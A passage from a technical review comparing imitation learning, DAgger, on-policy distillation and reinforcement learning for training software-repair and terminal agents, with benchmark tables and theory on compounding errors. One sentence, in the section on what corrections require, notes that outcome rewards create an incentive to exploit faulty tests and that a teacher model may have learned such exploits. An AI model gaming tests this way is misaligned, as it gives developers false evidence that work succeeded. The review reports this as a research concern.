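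They then ran two stages of RL with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using ten attempts per task and a penalty for taking too many steps. The second stage doubled the amount of text the model could read and the maximum number of steps. It also dropped tasks that the model usually solved or had never solved. The last two columns below cover SWE-rebench, a collection of newer tasks. Golubev and colleagues kept its May and June tasks out of training.

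| Stage | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, solved at least once in ten attempts | SWE-rebench, May | SWE-rebench, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| Imitation of its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| First RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| Second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

RL contributed 18.5 of the 27.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, or about two thirds. Most of that came from the first RL stage. The second added 3.3 points there and almost nothing on the newer tasks, and some of the 3.3 may come from testing the final model with a longer context. Among these experiments, this is the best support for the ceiling argument, because the model more than tripled its score without training on any runs by a stronger model.

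It is less clear whether RL taught the model to solve tasks it could not solve before. After imitation, the model could already solve 43.0% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, so much of the later gain may come from solving those tasks more reliably. The ten-attempt score rose by 15 points during RL, but that rise could also have come from better odds on tasks the model could already solve on rare occasions. For example, raising the success rate on a task from 2% to 20% raises the chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts from 18% to 89%.

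Song and colleagues show what RL adds when there is a strong teacher. Their two teachers attempted each task between 3 and 12 times. Song and colleagues kept successful runs of at most 100 steps, and only from tasks that the teachers sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on these runs scored 57.8%, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of the successful runs. RL then raised the score to 61.4%, so task selection and RL each added 3.6 points. A 4-billion-parameter student gained more from RL, going from 27.6% to 33.4%.

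RL also changed how the larger student worked. It averaged about 94 steps per task after imitation and about 111 after RL, when many runs lasted 120 to 140 of the permitted 150 steps. It also ran more commands and made more edits. Song and colleagues had removed every demonstration longer than 100 steps, so the student learned to keep working for longer than any example had shown. This is a modest case of reward selecting behaviour absent from the demonstrations, although the student was mostly doing more of what it already knew how to do.

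The advantage almost disappears if the agent can try several times. Song and colleagues had each model attempt every task eight times and used another model, trained to predict test results, to choose the best patch. The student trained by imitation alone reached 70.2%, and the one with added RL reached 70.8%. Here RL seems mainly to have made the agent more likely to succeed on its first attempt, which still matters when each attempt takes hours.

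Han and colleagues tested whether a more detailed reward would help. Tests can't distinguish between two failed attempts, even if one found the right file and the other never came close. For each task, they had one model write a list of criteria, such as which functions the agent should change and whether it avoids pointless repetition. A second model scored the whole trajectory against this list. The reward is

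$$R = \gamma p + (1-\gamma)s, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \gamma < 1$$

where $p$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail, and $s$ is the score for the trajectory, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.7$, an attempt that passes with a poor score of 0.2 gets 0.76, and a failed attempt with an excellent score of 0.9 gets 0.27. Every pass beats every failure, but a group of failed attempts now provides something to learn from.

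The 30-billion-parameter student scored 59.2% after imitation, 61.1% after RL with tests alone, and 63.5% after RL with the added score. The corresponding results for the 4-billion-parameter student were 37.8%, 36.2%, and 38.9%. Each difference is small enough that chance could explain it. The added score is also a model's judgement of good work, so using it brings back some of the dependence on a teacher.

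### What the small gains mean

After imitation of a strong teacher, RL with test rewards alone changed these scores by −1.6 to +5.8 points. These results don't rule out much larger gains from RL.

None of these experiments tested a student that had reached its teacher's level. Song and colleagues measured their student at 57.8% and newer versions of its two teachers at 68.4% and 66.2% in the same harness, so the student probably still had plenty to learn from imitation. They also matched the RL tasks to the imitation data, which excluded tasks the teachers always failed. The student therefore got little practice on tasks its teachers couldn't do, where RL should help most if the ceiling argument is right.

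The amount of imitation beforehand also affects how much RL can add. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, the OpenThoughts-Agent paper, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) ran RL on Qwen3-8B from several starting points. The untuned model performed so badly in the harness that it couldn't benefit. The best final result came from a model that had done only a little imitation before RL, ahead of models trained by imitation alone or RL alone. Together, the two stages raised Qwen3-8B's score by an average of 18 points. If the same holds for larger models, the 3.6 points that Song and colleagues measured after extensive imitation may understate what RL could add after less imitation. Raoof and colleagues only had the resources to run RL on the 8-billion-parameter model, so they didn't test this.

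They also found that the choice of RL tasks moved average scores by up to 7.6 points, compared with about 2 points of variation between repeated runs. The best tasks were programming-contest puzzles rewritten as single Python functions, with solutions of around 20 lines. None required the agent to navigate a large project, yet training on them improved results on repository and terminal tasks. The model learned to replace long loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring, patching and submitting. In this case, RL apparently taught it better working habits rather than new knowledge of software projects.

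The same caution applies to the large gains from imitation. Song and colleagues' student model gained more than 50 points from a very low start, while Qwen3-32B gained about half as much from a higher start and ended in a similar range. The size of the gain therefore reflects the weakness of the starting model as much as the method. Easy improvements, such as learning to write valid commands, are also counted toward whichever kind of training comes first.

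Song and colleagues report that imitation gains flatten beyond about 48,000 examples and suggest that this is a saturation point. This would be a reason to switch to RL, but it is unclear how many distinct examples they used. They describe a training set of about 60,000 examples, but their table of filtered trajectories adds up to only 12,567. They made five passes over the data, which would bring the total to about 63,000. If the 60,000 figure counts repeated passes, the plateau shows that repeating the same demonstrations stops helping, but it is little evidence about whether new ones would help.

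The companies that run RL at the largest scale could settle much of this, but they publish little about it. The DeepSeek-V4 report is more than 50 pages long but, as Raoof and colleagues note, describes the training data in two paragraphs.

### Long tasks leave RL little to learn from

The ceiling argument applies most strongly to long tasks, where good demonstrations are hardest to find. RL has trouble with these tasks too. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes tasks on which a single attempt can last hours and one bad decision reduces the reward to zero. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, every attempt fails in 81% of GRPO groups of four, and the model learns nothing from those groups. At a 1% success rate, every attempt fails in 96% of groups of four and 90% of groups of ten.

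Training with outcome rewards can also be fragile. DeepSWE's developers kept training stable by ignoring attempts that ran out of time or steps. When Song and colleagues did the same, rewards fell steadily until training collapsed, so they gave partial credit to unfinished attempts.

SPROUT tries to rescue failed attempts by returning to a point before they went wrong:

1. After every step, the system saves the agent's files and its conversation.
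2. The agent makes two ordinary attempts at the task.
3. If both fail, the same model reads the failed runs along with the tests' error messages. It chooses steps worth returning to and writes a new action for each.
4. The system restores the saved files and conversation, carries out the new action, and lets the agent continue without further help. Each original attempt gets three continuations, making a group of eight.
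5. During training, the model sees the new actions without the error messages or the analysis that led to them.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO on the same software tasks. DeepSWE in this table is a 2026 benchmark, unrelated to the RL-trained model of the same name.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Ordinary GRPO | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 62.7% | 74.5% | 84.3% |
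| DeepSWE | 37.2% | 33.6% | 40.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 49.4% | 39.3% | 64.0% |

Ordinary GRPO improved one benchmark score and lowered the other two. SPROUT improved all three and reduced the time per training step from 3.77 hours to 2.28. But the benchmarks are small. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, so GRPO's loss and SPROUT's gain there are each about four tasks and could easily be chance. GRPO's loss on Terminal-Bench, about nine of 89 tasks, is less likely to be chance. It suggests that rewarding an agent for fixing bugs can damage its other skills.

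SPROUT overcomes the shortage of successes partly by using a form of imitation. When both original attempts fail, each successful continuation gets an advantage of 1 and each failed one gets 0. Training then makes the successful continuations more likely, while the failed ones have no effect, much as in imitation of filtered demonstrations. The teacher is the same model with access to error messages that it won't have in normal use. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as distilling guided behaviour into the agent rather than as on-policy optimisation.

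SPROUT relies heavily on the error messages. In a separate test without training, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE tasks. The model solved 42.5% with a single attempt, 85.8% with the full method, and 53.1% when it could see only whether each attempt had passed or failed.

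## Whether small errors compound over long tasks

SPROUT sends an agent back to the step where its attempt went wrong. Plain imitation never trains the student on its own mistakes. In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how costly this could be on long tasks, and Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short version of the calculation. Suppose the student departs from what its teacher would do with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and that after its first error it is lost for the rest of the task. The first error happens at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it costs that step and every later one. In a task of $T$ steps, the expected number of lost steps is

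$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \;\le\; \min\{T,\ \varepsilon T^2\}$$

With an error rate of 1% and no ability to recover, the student loses about 2 steps of a 20-step task and about 37 of a 100-step task. If it recovered from each error immediately, it would lose only 0.2 and 1. Making the task five times as long multiplies the loss by about 19 when the student can't recover, and by 5 when it can.

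Coding benchmarks give no credit for good steps in a failed repair, so the chance of success is a more natural measure for agents than a per-step score. If one unrepaired error is enough to ruin the patch, a student that errs on 1% of steps succeeds 82% of the time over 20 steps and 37% of the time over 100. Because a task can fail only once, the failure rate at first grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps $T$, which is slower than growth with $T^2$. At that error rate, a task of a thousand steps would still almost always fail.

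The calculation assumes that the error rate is the same for tasks of any length and that the student never recovers from an error, but neither has to be true.

### What the theory assumes

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether a cleverer algorithm could keep the loss from growing quadratically with task length. They studied tasks with a finite list of situations, where the student has to learn the right action for each one separately. With $N$ demonstrations and $|S|$ situations, plain imitation loses at most on the order of $|S|T^2/N$. They proved that no algorithm does better on the hardest tasks, even if it can act in the environment and ask the teacher for advice as it goes. In a situation that never came up in training, the student doesn't know what the teacher would do or where each action leads, and in the hardest tasks it can't recover from a wrong choice there. If the student knows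 in advance how the environment responds to every action, the loss falls to the order of $T^{3/2}$.

Rajaraman and colleagues also point out that the 2010 paper's example doesn't establish a general limit, because plain imitation learns that task perfectly from one demonstration.

This setting fits language-model agents poorly. An agent's situation is the whole text of its run so far, which almost never repeats, so nearly every situation would count as new and the bound would be too large to be useful. In practice, a student that has learned to search for a class name in Django can do the same in another project.

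Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, cover a case much closer to language models. Their student uses the same parameters at every step and trains on the log loss, which is the loss $L(\theta)$ that developers of agents use. For a teacher that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

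Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\pi_E$ is the teacher, $\hat\pi$ is the trained student, $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the student could learn, and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps doesn't appear in the bound. If the logarithm is 100, $R$ is 1, and there are 10,000 demonstrations, the student's success rate is within 8 percentage points of its teacher's, whether the task takes 20 steps or 2,000.

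This works because the proof counts runs instead of steps. If a candidate student would depart from the teacher at some point in 1% of runs, it will almost certainly depart from the teacher in some of 10,000 demonstrations, so training will reject it in favour of a candidate that fits them all. The length of the runs makes no difference. Covariate shift doesn't matter either, because student and teacher are in identical situations until their first disagreement, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the teacher's runs as on the student's.

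A coding agent meets most of the conditions. It uses one set of parameters throughout, and the tests score it once, so $R$ is 1 for a task of any length. Its teacher acts randomly, however, because the harness normally samples the teacher's tokens at random. With a random teacher, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The number of steps still doesn't appear in the bound as long as $R$ is fixed. Foster and colleagues show that if every step had its own reward, a random teacher could bring back the quadratic dependence on the number of steps.

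The doubtful condition is that some setting of the student's parameters must reproduce the teacher exactly. A 32-billion-parameter student probably can't do this for a 480-billion-parameter teacher. If even the best student departs from the teacher at some fixed rate per step, task length matters again, and Foster and colleagues' bound for the basic form of imitation grows with $RT$ times that rate. A student that departs from the teacher on 0.1% of steps could lose around 10 percentage points of success over 100 steps, and nearly all of it over a few thousand.

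Their experiments fit this reading. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, longer runs did not increase the student's shortfall. In both, the student had the same network design as the teacher, so it could in principle copy the teacher exactly. They also trained a small language model to close sequences of open brackets in the right order, and its shortfall rose with sequence length. Longer sequences required a more complex teacher network, which was harder to learn.

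The harm from small errors does not necessarily grow quadratically with task length for language-model agents. It probably still grows with task length, though more slowly, whenever the student is much smaller than its teacher, and the student's ability to recover from errors then matters a great deal.

### DAgger

The standard way to teach recovery is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It goes like this:

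1. Train a first student on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the student act in the environment, with the teacher taking some of the steps.
3. In every situation this produces, ask the teacher what it would do there.
4. Pair each situation with the teacher's answer, add the pairs to the dataset, and train the student again on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat, giving the teacher fewer of the steps each time.

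With DAgger, the student still learns only to copy the teacher, but it copies what the teacher would do after the student's own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell tested the method on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the teacher, and on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the teacher. DAgger did better than earlier methods in both games.

How much DAgger can help depends on how easily mistakes can be repaired. Foster and colleagues measure this with $\mu$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. DAgger's guarantee is a bound on lost reward that grows with $\mu T$. When each step earns a reward, this bound is linear in the length of the task if $\mu$ is small, and quadratic again if a single mistake can lose everything. Coding agents are well suited to DAgger in this respect because they can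 undo most wrong edits, though they can't recover the steps they used on them or the space the edits take up in their context.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under their assumptions, no method that queries the teacher can improve on log-loss imitation for every kind of student, though querying can help a great deal for particular kinds. They construct a two-step task in which the teacher's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but the correct second action is simple whatever happened at the first step. Plain imitation needs many demonstrations to learn the complicated pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn to recover at the second step. A coding agent may be in a similar position, because it is hard to predict which of ten reasonable searches a teacher will try first, but usually clear what to do after opening the wrong file.

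### DAgger on software repair

Li and colleagues adapted DAgger to coding agents in 2026. At each turn, the teacher writes an action, which becomes the training target, and a random draw decides whether the harness carries out that action or the student's. Suppose the student reads the Django bug report and opens the login page's code instead of searching for the class. If the draw picks the student's action, the run continues with that file open. The student then trains on two examples. The first pairs the original situation with the teacher's search, and the second pairs the situation with the wrong file open with whatever the teacher would do next.

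Training has five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher takes every turn in the first round, 80% of turns on average in the second, and 60% in the remaining three. The student therefore never takes most of the turns, whereas the original method hands over almost all of them. Li and colleagues also train on each new batch alone instead of the accumulated dataset. They filter out runs that end without a valid patch, but don't check whether the patch passes the tests.

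They compared this with other methods on students of 4 and 8 billion parameters, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher. All the training tasks came from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues with tests. The scores below are for the 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that would run on their system.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
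| SFT on the teacher's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger beat ordinary imitation by 4.4 points for the smaller student and 6.4 for the larger, or about 20 and 30 tasks. One score at this level has a standard error of about 2 points, so the smaller gain could partly be luck. The methods rank in nearly the same order at both sizes, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

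The amount of data is a bigger concern, because ordinary imitation used 684 successful runs while DAgger's five rounds produced up to 2,560. Li and colleagues also compared the methods at matched amounts of training data, using the 4B student and 100 of the benchmark's tasks. DAgger kept improving and reached 26%, while imitation peaked at 20% and slipped to 19%. This is better evidence that the source of the situations matters, although the final gap is about seven tasks.

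GRPO's poor result is weak evidence about how well outcome rewards work. Li and colleagues trained with it on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338 available. They also started from the untrained model, which didn't submit a patch on almost half of the benchmark. Golubev and colleagues had far more success with RL when they used thousands of tasks and first trained their model on its own successful runs.

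### Evidence that the student drifts

Li and colleagues tested whether imitation leaves the student unprepared for the situations it gets itself into. They had the 4B student attempt 100 SWE-Gym tasks alone and measured how far its token probabilities were from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With ordinary imitation, the average divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126. With DAgger, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there.

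The rise is consistent with covariate shift, since further training on the teacher's situations made the student less like the teacher in the situations it reached itself. But overfitting to a small set of successful runs might produce a similar curve. DAgger's curve levels off well above zero, which suggests that the 4-billion-parameter student cannot fully match its 30-billion-parameter teacher. Foster and colleagues' result depends on the student being able to do so. Many of the remaining differences, however, may be harmless variations in wording.

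Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 assign a main cause of failure to each unsolved task. Ordinary imitation mostly taught the 4B model to submit a patch, which it did on 98% of tasks, up from 52%. The share was almost the same with DAgger. Among failed patches, 16% had a syntax or runtime error after DAgger, compared with 20% after ordinary imitation.

They conclude that the main remaining limit is how much text the model can read, because running out of context was the most common reason DAgger runs ended without a patch. But those runs make up only about ten of the 466 tasks. More than 300 others ended with a submitted patch that didn't work, and in nearly two thirds of these the judge simply found that the fix was wrong. This evidence suggests that not knowing how to fix the bug is still a much larger problem than running out of context.

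### Letting the teacher finish

In the simpler scheme in the table's fifth row, the student works alone for a random number of turns and the teacher completes the task. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had already developed a version of it in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They switch to the teacher after a random number of turns between 0 and 30, without telling it that another model did the earlier work. The student trains only on the teacher's part of the run. In one of their examples, the student fails to find a bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then finds and patches it, solving the task.

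The advantage of letting the teacher finish is that the result can be tested. Lauffer and colleagues discard every run whose patch fails the tests, which they couldn't do if the teacher only suggested a next step that nobody carried out.

Lauffer and colleagues also show that weaker open models tend to fall into loops, such as reading the same file in small pieces for dozens of turns. An agent reads its own earlier actions before choosing the next one, so each repetition makes the situation look less like anything in the teacher's demonstrations. When the researchers embedded runs as points in a space where similar text lies close together, the distance between student and teacher grew as the runs went on. Some looping runs eventually pass the tests, but training on these made the student worse, so the researchers remove any run with the same action three times in a row or 20 consecutive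 file-reading commands.

Lauffer and colleagues report that training on corrected runs raised SWE-bench Verified scores, relative to ordinary imitation, by 14% for a 7-billion-parameter student and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter student, or roughly three and five percentage points. The final 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.0%. An existing model that other researchers had trained by ordinary imitation, on about the same number of runs, scored 36.4% in Lauffer and colleagues' tests, but its developers had published a score of 40.2%. The gain from corrections is therefore about the same size as the difference between two measurements of one model.

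They also found that training on runs the student had completed entirely alone could lower its score considerably, even when they kept only successful runs. Golubev and colleagues got the opposite result with a similar procedure. Their model started out much weaker, so it may have had more to learn from its few successes.

### Scoring every token

In on-policy distillation, the teacher never acts and only scores the student's tokens. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an AI company, sets the advantage of a token $x$ to

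$$A(x) = \log \pi_E(x \mid s) - \log \pi_\theta(x \mid s)$$

where $s$ is everything before the token. If the student and teacher both give it a probability of 0.9, the advantage is zero. Suppose instead that the student has reached the Django fix and types `$` with probability 0.6, where the teacher would do so with probability 0.01. The advantage is about −4.1, and the update makes `$` much less likely. Ordinary imitation penalises a student for failing to expect what the teacher did, and this method penalises it for doing what the teacher wouldn't.

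Thinking Machines compares the training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on outcome rewards is like playing without a coach and hearing only who won. Imitation is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each of your own moves.

The grading can be quite precise. In one of the company's examples, a 4-billion-parameter student is asked how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan and treats the question as arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalise the words where the reasoning goes wrong, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from the earlier reasoning.

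The best-known results come from mathematics. According to Qwen3's developers, whose figures Thinking Machines quotes, a model trained by imitation scored 55.0% on a set of competition problems. RL raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% using 1,800. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines took a student from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. By extending a trend line, it estimated that ordinary imitation would have needed around 2 million. These problems involve no tools and no environment that the student can damage, so they are a weak test of whether errors compound.

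In Li and colleagues' software repair experiments, on-policy distillation barely outperformed ordinary imitation for the 4B student and outperformed it by 2.8 points for the 8B one. They attribute the method's slow start to the weak student's early runs, which mostly fail, so the teacher gives feedback on situations with little hope of success. The method also can't introduce behaviour that the student never tries. Thinking Machines addresses both problems by first training the student with ordinary imitation.

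*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* finds that on-policy distillation works only when teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training didn't cover. Large developers still use it. Nvidia trained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model on the model's own attempts, with feedback from more than ten specialised teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

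### What the corrections require

None of these methods uses an outcome reward to update the model. DAgger and teacher-finished runs use the same log loss as ordinary imitation, and on-policy distillation uses the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines calls its signal "unhackable" because the student can only score well by doing what the teacher would probably do. This removes the incentive to exploit faulty tests, though the teacher may have learned to exploit them in its own training.

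On-policy distillation, DAgger and teacher-finished runs all need a teacher that can respond to the student's situations during training, which a stored collection such as Together AI's 258,000 trajectories can't do. On-policy distillation also needs the teacher's token probabilities. The other two need only the teacher's text, but a developer has to pay to generate it. In Li and colleagues' scheme, the teacher writes an action at every turn, even when the harness ignores it.

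Human teachers would be even slower, because a programmer would have to pick up thousands of half-finished repairs, read what the agent had done, and decide what to do next. This might be practical for a few hundred important tasks. Corrections help a student get closer to the limit of what imitation can achieve, but they don't raise that limit.

### How long the demonstrations should be

A student model can also learn some error recovery from ordinary demonstrations, because the runs of language-model teachers contain failed commands, wrong guesses and repairs. These often come late in a run, so a developer who cuts long trajectories short to save money may remove them.

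Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, tested this by training copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 59,407 terminal trajectories, cut off after 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They gave each model eight attempts at every task in the original Terminal-Bench.

| | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 12K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
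| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Successes after a command error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Training time (hours) | 10.2 | 21.7 | 35.4 | 50.8 |

Longer examples helped only up to 12,000 tokens. Dang and colleagues report that agents trained on the shortest examples tended to give up after an error, while those trained on the longest often kept working when they should have stopped.

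One task is to modernise an old Fortran program's build, which has to fail before the agent can repair it. The student trained on 4,000 tokens solved it in two of eight attempts, and the one trained on 16,000 tokens solved it in seven. On a task that involves writing a web scraper, the 4,000-token student never recovered after seeing the bug, and in some attempts it decided that the faulty output was acceptable. The 16,000-token student often recovered, but in other attempts it had a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and broke the script while trying to fix it. It solved the task in five of eight attempts, while the student trained on 8,000 tokens solved it in all eight.

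The totals show improved recovery less clearly than these cases do. Successes after a command error rose from 61 to 83, but successes without one also rose, from 17 to 27. Recoveries made up 78% of all successes with the shortest training examples and 75% with the longest, so longer examples may have made the student better at everything. Dang and colleagues caution that a difference of one or two successes on a single task is within the noise.

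One explanation for the plateau is a trade-off in trajectory length. Cutting trajectories short keeps the student from seeing the later behaviour, but the later parts of different runs have less in common, so the student needs more data to learn from them. The classical argument leaves out this difficulty, which would make the late stages the hardest to learn even if the student never drifted from its teacher.

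One remedy is to train in two stages. The student first learns from every trajectory up to 8,000 tokens, then from the 75% of trajectories up to 16,000 tokens whose later parts it already finds most predictable. This raised successful attempts from 110 to 126. Control runs suggest that the order of training mattered more than the selection, since the student still succeeded in 123 attempts when the second stage used all the long trajectories and in 122 when it used a random 75% of them.

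## Whether supervised training generalises as well as reinforcement learning

Dang and colleagues trained and tested their student models on terminal tasks. Agents in ordinary use also meet tasks unlike any in their demonstrations, and many researchers expect agents trained by imitation to handle these worse than agents trained with RL. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained the same model separately with each method, then tested both versions after changing the rules of the task. Their title became a slogan, and most later work on the question responds to it.

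### Changing the rules after training

The model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, reads both text and images, and it learned two tasks. The first is a card game in which the player gets four cards and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each card once and equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. The second task is to follow written directions through a city, one action at a time. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and was tested with relative ones such as "slightly left". Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

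Chu and colleagues first trained the model with SFT on expert answers, then continued training it with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computing for each. In two further tests they kept the rules and changed the pictures. They replaced black-suited cards with red ones, and New York streets with routes in nine cities around the world.

| Test under changed conditions | Starting point | More SFT | RL |
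|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, new values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, new values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, new directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, new directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for new directions measure correct single steps, and the others measure completed tasks. More SFT lowered every score, while RL raised them all, but some of the effects are small. RL raised the score on new card values by only about three points, and the model still failed about six games in seven. The test in other cities has 18 routes, of which the starting model completed 3, the SFT model 2 and the RL model 14. RL's gain is large enough to take seriously, but SFT's loss is a single route.

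RL also depended on the SFT that came before it. When Chu and colleagues skipped SFT and applied RL directly in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling replies from which the program couldn't extract an answer to score. RL also couldn't restore the performance of a model that SFT had overtrained until it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. This fits Raoof and colleagues' finding that a little imitation was the best preparation for RL.

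Chu and colleagues blamed SFT rather than the demonstrations. They had added imperfect attempts to the card-game data, with the errors and the checker's messages left in, and the model still got worse under the new rule. But the data could still be the cause, because every training prompt described the rules in the same way and the expert answers gave a formula or an action with no extended reasoning. Later researchers changed both the prompts and the answers.

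### Fixed instructions and missing reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. They used versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The students may have learned to ignore the instructions. If every training prompt names the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", that part of the prompt never helps to predict the answer. A test of this used fake versions of the puzzle, in which the prompt told the student to use numbers for the moves but the checker accepted only the old words. A Qwen student trained on bare answers scored 93% on the fake version of Sokoban, but 0% when the checker required the numbers. The student could still solve the puzzle,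 but it failed because it kept using the words from training.

To vary the instructions, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example and explained in the prompt what each word meant. This restored performance when the moves had new names but did not help with harder puzzles. Performance on those improved when the demonstrations included step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the Qwen student's results on Sokoban after training only on a six-by-six grid with one box.

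| Training | Same as training | Moves renamed as numbers | Ten-by-ten grid | Two boxes | Both harder changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, answers, varied instructions | 91% | 89% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied instructions | 100% | 98% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after a short SFT stage | 90% | 69% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

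The card game showed the same pattern. Under the face-card values that Chu and colleagues had used as their test, the Qwen student scored 6% after SFT on bare answers, 89% after SFT with reasoning and varied instructions, and 80% after RL. RL did clearly better only in a game with five cards instead of four, where the Llama model scored 37% after RL and 23% after the best SFT recipe.

This explains the original collapse convincingly, but it is less convincing as a general defence of SFT. A student that has seen thousands of random names for "up" has learned that names change, so a new name is no longer an unfamiliar situation. This kind of training requires the developer to know in advance what will vary. SERA's stray "submit" calls inside Claude Code are an example of what happens when the developer doesn't. Training on several harnesses would probably fix that fault, but a developer can't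 list every way a long task might differ from the demonstrations.

The RL baseline was also weak. After RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of the Sokoban puzzles it trained on, so beating it on harder puzzles is weak evidence about RL at its best. Lin and colleagues also reported the checkpoint of each model with the best average over the test conditions, which inflates every method's scores.

Lin and colleagues took the reasoning in the demonstrations from Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained with RL on the same task. They sampled 16 responses per problem and kept the correct ones. Their recipe therefore still requires RL to train the teacher, though not the student.

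### Training for long enough

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also point out that the original experiment lacked long reasoning traces. They raise a different problem with a study by Huan and colleagues, which found that SFT on mathematics helped little in other subjects. That study trained for only a short time, and they suspected it had stopped too early.

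They generated 20,480 correct solutions to mathematics problems with Qwen3-32B, each including a long reasoning trace, and trained several models on them. After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics, but its scores in other subjects had barely risen and some had fallen, which reproduced the earlier result. They then continued for eight passes. Scores outside mathematics typically dipped, recovered, and then rose above the untrained model's. Over the same period, the model went from writing very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths to writing shorter, more accurate ones.

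They also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on four kinds of demonstrations, none of which contained programming or science questions. The next table shows the results after full training.

| Training data | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
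| The same maths, final summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| NuminaMath, a public set of solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game, with reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, for Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target, much as in the card game that SFT had supposedly only memorised. Training a model to copy worked examples of Countdown raised its scores in competition mathematics, programming and science. Ren and colleagues think the model picked up general habits from the traces, such as checking a result and backing out of a dead end. Training on NuminaMath, their example of low-quality solutions, made the model worse at almost everything, including mathematics.

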